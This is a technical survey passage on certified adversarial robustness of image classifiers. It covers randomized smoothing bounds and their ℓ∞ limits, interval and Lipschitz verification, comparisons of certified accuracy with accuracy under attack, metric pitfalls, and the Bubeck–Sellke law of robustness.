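The left-hand inequality is the smoothing bound and the right-hand one is the isoperimetric inequality. The shifted set lies inside the expanded set A_ε, so its probability is at most P(A_ε). But the isoperimetric inequality only bounds P(A_ε) from below, so it gives no upper bound on the probability of the shifted set. Among sets with a given probability, half-spaces can increase the most in probability when shifted, and they increase the least when expanded. If a half-space shifts outwards, perpendicular to its boundary, the shifted and expanded sets are the same and all three quantities are equal.

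The terms can be far apart. For example, in 784 dimensions with σ = 1, if a ball around the mean has a probability of 1%, expanding it by 1 raises its probability to 19%, while shifting it by 1 lowers it slightly, to about 0.9%. The middle term is 9%.

For very small distances, both results depend on the same function, I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Under standard Gaussian noise, expanding a set of probability p by a tiny ε adds at least about I(p) × ε to its probability, because every part of the boundary moves outwards. Shifting the set by the same distance changes its probability by at most about I(p) × ε, because the shift adds probability on one side and may remove it on the other. Mossel and Neeman (2012), in *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space*, use both bounds to study sets that almost achieve equality in the isoperimetric inequality.

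Dominique Bakry and Michel Ledoux proved the bound on shifts in the 1990s, before randomized smoothing existed, for a broad class of random processes that includes the spread of heat on curved spaces. Bakry, Gentil and Ledoux (2012), in *On Harnack inequalities and optimal transportation*, describe it as a kind of reverse isoperimetric inequality. In flat space, running the heat process for time t amounts to adding Gaussian noise with σ² = 2t, and a corollary in their paper then becomes exactly the Lipschitz bound of Salman and colleagues.

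### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The isoperimetric inequality itself does apply to noisy images, but it gives a limit on robustness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered the noisy copies of one correctly classified image, assuming that the noise does not change the true label. Let μ be the share of copies that an ordinary, unsmoothed classifier gets wrong. Expanding the error region by r raises its probability to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ), which reaches one half at r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most

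−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

If p = 1 − μ, this equals the smoothing radius. If the base classifier is correct on 99% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier is correct everywhere within 1.16 of the clean image, and at least half the noisy copies lie within 1.16 of an input that the base classifier gets wrong.

For a classifier with a flat boundary, −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is also the exact distance from the clean image to the nearest error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. A classifier can therefore make few errors under large random noise even when the nearest error is very close to the clean image.

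Ford and colleagues tested these predictions on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Some were trained normally, some on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network adversarially. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies and ran 200 steps of PGD from each to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The median distances were close to the isoperimetric maximum in all five networks. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

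They also measured distances from the clean images, where the inequality gives no bound, and most were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest differences were for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network was given noisy copies of a panda image at σ = 0.08 and labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so little can be inferred from the error rate for one wrong label about how close the others are.

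The restriction to noisy copies is necessary. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere within 5.7 of a clean image and wrong everywhere else. At σ = 0.1 it gets about 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and most copies lie within 0.23 of an error because the noise moves them almost 5.7 from the clean image. But the clean image itself is 5.7 from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found an exception to the flat-boundary pattern in the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. That network resists small changes better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise.

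These results also suggest a quick test for masked gradients, which is to check whether a defence improves accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues measured several published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues' work had discredited, and none did. The test needs no gradients, so masking cannot distort the result. Failing it is only a warning sign, however, since the MNIST network would fail too.

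### What the certificate covers and what it costs

A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. f may still mislabel x, or an image a tiny distance away, because a few isolated errors hardly affect the vote that determines g's output. The defender therefore has to deploy g to get the protection.

The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. At 99.9%, Cohen and colleagues' procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this allows up to ten false certificates on average. The chance comes only from the noise the defender draws, so an attacker cannot raise it above 0.1% by choosing a difficult image.

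The defender can predict a label from far fewer copies, because finding the winner does not require a precise value of p. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, using 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the defender abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker can move an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The true winner stays the same, but the defender's sample may be too small to identify it.

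Certification with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 hours.

The noise also makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. More noise allows certificates that cover larger distances, but fewer images get any certificate.

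### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 changes, while most attack benchmarks use the ℓ∞ norm. A change of up to ε in each of n values can have an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. For ImageNet, √n is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, or 0.33/255, which is about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires noise with σ = 1.6, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

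The conversion requires a smaller ℓ2 radius for smaller images. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that radius.

Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. Suppose the defender adds independent noise of any shape, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each of n pixel values. The sum of the noise has standard deviation σ√n and is almost Gaussian for large n. Suppose also that the base classifier labels an image "dark" if its total brightness is below a threshold, set so that 99% of the noisy copies of some image are "dark". Raising every pixel value by t raises the total by t × n, so most noisy copies are no longer "dark" once t exceeds about 2.33σ/√n. A certificate that uses only the vote share must hold for this classifier too, so it cannot guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius from a 99% share.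 For ImageNet with σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.76/255.

Three papers from 2020 proved general barriers of this kind. Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. Yang, Duan and colleagues reached a similar limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* for any certificate that uses only the vote shares. Blum, Dick and colleagues showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise in almost every pixel must grow in proportion to √n, until it overwhelms the image. These results do not limit certificates that use more information about the base classifier.

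The barrier can apply to a certified radius even when the formula for that radius does not contain n. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists an example for noise with a density proportional to e^(−m/λ), where m is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ∞ radius is λ × ln(1/(2(1 − p))), but the typical size of the noise in each pixel grows in proportion to n × λ. To keep the noise's standard deviation at 0.5 for each ImageNet pixel value, λ must be about 0.000006. The radius for p = 0.99 is then 0.006/255, far smaller than with Gaussian noise.

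### Noise that adapts to the image

Standard smoothing uses the same σ for every image, but the best value varies by image. A larger σ could give a longer certificate to an image that f recognises even under heavy noise, but it may make an image with fine detail lose its correct label. Choosing σ separately for each image can break the proof, because the attacker's change might also alter the choice of σ. The votes at x and x + δ would then come from different smoothed classifiers.

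*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solved this by certifying the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier selects the noise level from a short list by vote, and its certificate gives a distance within which that choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using the chosen noise level and gets its own radius. Within the shorter of the two distances, the noise level is constant, so the ordinary theorem applies. Each step is allowed half of the total failure probability. Both classifiers use a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it.

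On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, relative to earlier methods with image-dependent noise. It needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. It eases the trade-off between small and large radii but does not remove the √n loss in the ℓ∞ norm.

Hong and colleagues instead vary the noise between pixels. If pixel value i gets noise with standard deviation σᵢ, dividing each value by its σᵢ turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing. The certificate then covers every change δ for which

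√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

This region is an ellipsoid that allows larger changes to the noisier pixels. The largest ℓ2 ball inside it has a radius of the smallest σᵢ times Φ⁻¹(p). Uneven noise therefore improves an ordinary ℓ2 certificate only if it raises p enough to offset the smallest σᵢ. Hong and colleagues trained networks to choose the noise pattern and reported relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii.

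### Faster certificates and what they guarantee

Some recent methods use fewer noisy copies, for example by stopping once the radius is stable. Two methods from 2026 replace the copies altogether, which changes the guarantee.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. Because the surrogate's predictions can be too high, they compared them with sampled votes on a separate set of calibration images and chose a safety margin to subtract from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts a share of 97% and the margin is 2 percentage points, then p = 0.95 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.82. Certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of that of the sampling method, which used up to 10,000 copies per image. After about 100,000 images, the computation saved makes up for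 the initial sampling and training.

Park and colleagues' confidence level is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of failure on any given image. Park and colleagues' failure rate could therefore be much higher on an unusual kind of image, or on images that an attacker has selected or altered. Their certificate also guarantees a constant label only for the smoothed classifier. If the deployed system returns the surrogate's label for an altered image, that label may differ from the original image's label despite the certificate.

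*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula. The method treats all but the last layer of the network as a linear function near the image, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes approximately Gaussian noise in the scores. It converts this into an approximate distribution over label probabilities and samples from that, which takes far less computation than running the network again. Certification was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, and the base classifier did not need training on noisy images.

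This method's confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but the radius also depends on how closely that distribution matches the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the certificate, but the linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28. Cohen and colleagues' slower procedure doesn't need the approximation because it runs the actual network on every noisy copy.

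## Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best network keeps 74% accuracy under attack, while the highest certified accuracy is 40%. These figures come from different networks, and nobody has certified the first, so its robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 74%. The difference may arise partly because attacks miss errors and partly because proofs fail on safe images. Training a network so that its robustness can be proved can also make it less accurate.

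### The current figures

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues gave 74% as the record for accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues had set it in 2024 by adversarially training a network on 300 million images from a diffusion model. The certified record at this budget belongs to SortNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes Lipschitz-based methods as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that budget. Among networks built from ordinary ReLU units, the student network of Melis and colleagues has the highest certified accuracy.

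The ℓ2 figures below come from two papers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al.) tests smoothed classifiers, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds Lipschitz-constrained networks with up to two billion parameters. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Large, adversarially trained | – | 74% | – | Brau and colleagues, 2026 |
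| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% | *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, 2022 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Small ReLU network | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | – | 57.0% | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | – | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | – | 52.4% | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
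| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | – | – | – | – | – |

The ℓ2 rows have no attack figures, so they show certified accuracy but not how much higher the true robust accuracy might be. The ImageNet row at ℓ∞ 4/255 is empty. Certified training for the ℓ∞ norm has mostly used smaller images, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares results on downscaled ImageNet images at only 1/255.

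The smoothing rows show recent measurements, which are not the highest published. Salman and colleagues certified slightly more in 2019, 58% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, and fine-tuning the classifier can raise the newer figures. Both smoothing rows use a fixed noise level. Sun and colleagues' method, which adapts the noise to the image, certified only 45.3% at a radius of 0.5, but it certified 17.8% at 1.25, where the fixed-noise classifier in the table certified nothing.

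### Certifying without random samples

Smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of each image. Two other techniques can certify an image in a single pass through the network.

Interval bounds track a range for every value in the network. At an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each pixel value x starts as the interval from x − ε to x + ε, and each layer converts the intervals of its inputs into intervals that must contain its outputs. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, give an example with two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. The output is

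y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The sum lies between −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. If y were the correct label's lead over a rival, the lower bound of 0 would prove that no change within the budget could put the rival ahead.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are far too wide because it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

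An exact verifier avoids them by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, both copies are 0. If it is positive, both equal x₁ + x₂ and cancel. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real adversarial example. Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so on an ordinary network the verifier often runs out of time.

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid the problem by design. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, and the margin directly gives a safe distance. For a linear layer in the ℓ2 norm, the constant is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to control it. A penalty during training can make the matrix preserve lengths, but only approximately. A formula can convert any set of parameters into an allowed matrix. The training algorithm can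 also keep the matrix length-preserving at every step, as in LipNeXt. SortNet is Lipschitz-constrained by design too, but in the ℓ∞ norm.

Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a constrained one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The constrained network's label was guaranteed to stay the same for changes of length up to 0.24.

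The Lipschitz constraint excludes some useful designs. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Constrained networks still improve as they get larger. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making each layer four times as wide.

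### Exact verification against attacks

*CTBENCH* offers the cleanest comparison between proofs and attacks. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in different ways, then tested each version with strong attacks and an exact verifier. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
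| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Interval bounds | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| 2/255 | Mixture of both | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (EDAC, a newer method) | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | Mixture of both | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

Training with interval bounds penalises the network for the worst outcome the bounds allow, so it learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. This training left only 11 of the 10,000 test images undecided at 2/255, so the attacks missed errors on at most 11 images, and the verifier failed on at most 11 safe ones.

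Some of this agreement is expected, because the attack on these networks included the verifier's search for counterexamples. But accuracy under AutoAttack alone is almost as close to the certified accuracy. For a student network that Melis and colleagues trained on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 98.55% under AutoAttack and the verifier certified 98.53%, a difference of two images.

These results don't show that attacks are equally reliable on other networks. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained for certification have a less fragmented loss surface, which probably makes them easier both to attack and to verify. For the adversarially trained networks, a certified accuracy of "about 0%" again means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the time limit, so almost all of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack consists of undecided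 images.

### The cost of being provable

At 2/255, the network trained with interval bounds has a robust accuracy of at most 56.1%, so it fails on many images that the adversarially trained network may well get right. The mixed method recovers most of this loss. It adds the loss under attack to the interval loss:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × interval loss

Melis and colleagues used a version of this formula to train their student networks. As they lowered α step by step on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once training put too little pressure on the network to keep its intervals narrow.

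Networks trained with tighter bounds usually end up with lower certified accuracy than those trained with crude interval bounds. Researchers attribute this to the loss from tighter bounds, which changes more abruptly and is harder to minimise.

At 8/255, the mixed method and ordinary adversarial training both reach 36% accuracy under attack, but the mixed method is 24 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

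The record accuracy under attack, 74%, is 38 points above the 35.8% certified by Melis and colleagues, whose two networks allow a rough breakdown of the gap. Under attack, their small teacher network scored 32 points less than the record network, and the student scored 5 points less than the teacher. Less than 1 point of the student's score is undecided. By this accounting, most of the gap comes from the record network's larger size and extra training data. Loose proofs still matter indirectly, because they limit exact verification to small networks.

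Extra data also helps constrained networks, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. They also cite Bartoldson and colleagues, who extrapolate that raising accuracy under attack from 74% to a plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas training the record network took about 10²¹.

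Some apparent progress in certified training came from uneven comparisons. In earlier papers, the mixed method beat plain interval training at 8/255 by 0.47 points. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods with equal care, the lead shrank to 0.13 points, or 13 test images.

### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Exact verification is not available for smoothed classifiers, but an attack can test how far a certified radius falls short of the true safe distance. Cohen and colleagues took ImageNet images with a certified radius R and searched for adversarial examples somewhat further away. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. So for about half the images, the true safe distance is less than twice the certified radius. For the rest, either the true safe distance is at least twice the certified radius or the attack missed an adversarial example.

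Some of the caution in certified accuracy comes from using only the winning class's share of the votes, which gives no certificate when that share is below half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula that also uses the runner-up's share can still give one. For example, if the winner has 45% of the votes, the runner-up has 20% and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.18.

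### Errors that the standard attack misses

RobustBench's leaderboards list each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The two figures match for 34 of the 38 networks on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. This may be because AutoAttack is strong enough for those networks, or because nobody has tried hard to find a stronger attack.

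The largest difference is for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the modified network's accuracy was 44.78%, compared with 42.67% for the original network. An attack that used approximate gradients for the added operation found errors that AutoAttack had missed and reduced the modified network's accuracy to 42.25%, which eliminated the apparent gain.

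### Why two networks can change places

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can rank the same two networks differently. Melis and colleagues compared two ways of training a verifiable network with help from an adversarially trained teacher. Their own method, AD-CERT, imitates the teacher's output probabilities, while CC-DIST imitates its internal features. They used the same teacher, network design and verifier for both. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results were:

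| Method | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-DIST | 70.0% | 59.8% | 10.2% |
| AD-CERT | 68.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% |

CC-DIST would rank above AD-CERT by accuracy under attack but below it by certified accuracy. CC-DIST's robust accuracy lies between 59.8% and 70.0%, and AD-CERT's between 65.2% and 68.4%, so either network could be more robust. Ranking by certified accuracy favours networks that are easy to verify, and ranking by accuracy under attack favours networks that are hard to attack, neither of which is the same as being robust.

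The same conflict affects the settings of a smoothed classifier. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing against attacks that see only the classifier's outputs. The settings that gave strong certificates were very different from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy.

### The trouble with average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often report the average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a useless classifier can score well on this metric.

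Their example has two equally common labels and noise with σ = 1. Classifier A ignores the image and always returns the same label, so it is right half the time and its votes are always unanimous. Classifier B gives the correct label 90% of the votes on every image. The sample size alone determines which one looks better:

| Noisy copies per image | A: always the same label | B: 90% of votes on every image |
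|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 noisy copies, A has a higher average certified radius than B. With the usual 100,000 copies, A's average is about 1.9, while B's can never exceed 1.28. The problem would be visible in certified accuracy at a radius of 1, where B would score 100% and A only 50%.

The average radius is misleading for realistic classifiers too, because an image's radius grows fastest when the vote is nearly unanimous. Raising the winning class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to the image's radius, which raises the average as much as turning a misclassified image into one classified correctly with 76% of the votes. A training method can therefore raise the average by increasing the winning share on easy images while neglecting the hard ones.

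Sun and colleagues found this pattern in every specialised training method they examined. These methods left more images with almost no votes for the correct label than plain training on noisy images did. To test the explanation, they discarded hard images during training and gave easy ones extra weight. This produced the highest average certified radius reported on CIFAR-10 at the time.

Average certified radius has influenced which methods look like progress. Among ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with their own models, seven based the claim on this metric without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how the correct label's vote share is distributed across the test images, which shows how many images have a low share, unlike an average.

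### What an evaluator can claim

Mao and colleagues trained a network with the mixed method at 8/255. The verifier proved that at least 3,541 of the 10,000 test images are safe against every change within the budget. At most 3,602 are safe, because the network misclassified the rest, with or without an attack. If an adversarially trained network has only an attack figure, an evaluator can give only the upper bound.

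*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* explains that a single new adversarial example does not refute an accuracy-under-attack figure, since the figure already allows for failures. An adversarial example inside a certified radius does refute that image's certificate, though an evaluator should expect a few false certificates with smoothing.

A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it contains errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, a well-known method for Lipschitz certificates. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

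A common flaw in certification software is underestimating the Lipschitz constant. Many programs use an iterative method that approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. If the true constant is 1.2 and the program computes 1.0, every certified radius is 20% too large. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this error. Low-precision arithmetic can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact numbers. Running attacks inside certified radii is therefore a useful check on the software, even when the theorem is correct.

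Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack each apply only to the chosen norm and budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a Lipschitz-constrained CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42. Its accuracy was 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, so at least 21.5% of the test images were certified but misclassified under the attack. This can happen because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about four times the certified radius. A rotated or blurred photograph is usually much further from the original than that, and RobustBench tests for common corruptions of this kind separately.

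## Model size and the law of robustness

A Lipschitz certificate requires a network whose output changes slowly, and networks built that way label fewer images correctly than ordinary ones do, possibly because they are too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a smooth function needs many more parameters (adjustable numbers, such as a network's weights) to fit noisy labels than a steep one does. Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters, one for each equation to satisfy. Fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of values in each input.

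### The theorem

Below, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input, and p is the number of model parameters. The labels y are numbers between −1 and 1, and they contain noise, so the same input could have received a different label. The noise level σ² is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction. For example, if the true labels are +1 and −1 and 10% of them are flipped at random, the best predictions are +0.8 and −0.8, and σ² is 0.36.

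A model whose mean squared error on the training examples is σ² − ε has fitted some of the noise. Here ε measures how far the fit goes below the noise level. It has nothing to do with the perturbation budget, for which this theory needs another letter, ρ. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every function f in the model's family that fits this well satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

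up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Since σ is at most 1, the right-hand side is at least ε√(nd/p), the form in which people usually quote the law. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound, which falls to order 1 when p is about nd.

The theorem assumes data scaled to a length of about 1, so two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. A function that gives two such inputs the labels +1 and −1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. A fit with a constant of order 1 is therefore close to the smoothest possible.

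### A fixed function against random labels

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are fair coin flips, +1 or −1, and the model has to match all of them. Isoperimetry enters through the Lipschitz form of concentration. For every f with Lipschitz constant L,

P(|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c depends on the data and equals 1 for a Gaussian with typical length 1. The argument has four steps:

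1. Fix a function f before drawing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so f takes that label's value with probability at most 2e^(−d/(2cL²)).
2. About half the examples have that label, and f must take the rare value on every one of them. The probability of this is of order e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
3. If the family contains N functions this smooth, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large.
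4. A fit is therefore likely only if log N is at least of order nd/L². For a family with p parameters, log N is about p times a logarithmic factor, which gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

Suppose d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10. The rare value then has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, and a fixed function matches 50,000 random labels with a probability below about 10^−159,000. A model with p parameters of 32 bits each can express at most 2^(32p) functions, so it needs at least 16,500 parameters to have a real chance of fitting the labels. If L = 1, it needs at least 1.7 million parameters.

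If the parameters are real numbers, the family is infinite and step 3 fails. Bubeck and Sellke instead choose a finite grid of parameter settings, fine enough that every function in the family is close to a function whose parameters are on the grid.

They also allow for partly random labels and an approximate fit, writing each label as the best prediction plus a noise term z. A model f whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise, with f(x) × z averaging at least ε/4 over the training examples. A fixed smooth function stays close to its mean on most inputs, and the noise terms average to about zero, so such a correlation is again exponentially unlikely.

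The bound is close to the best possible. With n(d + 1) parameters, a model can store every training input and its label, and surround each input with a smooth bump of the right height. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart, so the bumps do not overlap, and the Lipschitz constant is of order 1. With fewer parameters, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first and then using the same construction gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p).

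### Conditions on the noise, the weights and the data

The noise level must be positive, because without noise a small, smooth rule could be exactly right. An example is a rule that separates dark images from light ones by their average brightness.

The law of robustness requires a limit on the size of the parameters. The limit may grow as any fixed power of n and d, because it enters the bound only through a logarithm. Without a limit, the digits of a single parameter could encode a choice from an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that matches at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points. Its Lipschitz constant is of order d^1.5 regardless of n, so the network violates the law of robustness once n is much larger than d².

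For a network with D layers, the general bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)). The dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate. A weight that a convolutional network uses in many places counts only once toward p. The law also applies to a large network compressed to s nonzero weights, but s replaces p, and the original size matters only through a logarithm.

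The law of robustness still holds when the inputs come from a mixture of isoperimetric clusters, provided there are far fewer clusters than training examples. The earlier example of dark grey and light grey images meets this condition, although its distribution as a whole is not concentrated. Mixtures are allowed because, even if a function has a different average on each cluster, those few averages cannot match thousands of independent noise terms.

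### What nd means for real datasets

The table gives nd for three standard training sets and the law's lower bound for a model with ten million parameters. The bound omits constant and logarithmic factors and sets ε/σ to 1.

| Dataset | Training images n | Values per image d | nd | √(nd/p) for p = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 3.9 |
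| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 139 |

These numbers show how the requirement scales but are not proven thresholds. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restates the law with explicit constants as

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/512) × √(nd/(cQ))

where Q is p times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term. For CIFAR-10 with c = 1 and the largest possible ε, which is 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires only that Q be at least about 590. Peter does not claim that the constants are the best possible, and the coin-flip count above gives a much higher minimum of 1.7 million parameters. Even that is only about a ninetieth of nd.

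Real images also do not vary freely in all d directions. Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would hold with d replaced by an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the images vary, but they proved this only for data spread over certain positively curved surfaces. For MNIST, published estimates of the effective dimension are slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke considered values from 15 to 150, which give a required size between 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters.

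They compared this range with an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who had adversarially trained MNIST networks of increasing size. As Bubeck and Sellke read the results, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The predicted range overlaps the upper part of this observed range and is closer to it than the 60,000 parameters given by the classical rule of one per example.

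This is weak support for the law, and Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative. The jump came at a fifth of the smallest predicted size, and they could choose the effective dimension from a tenfold range. The experiment also measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm.

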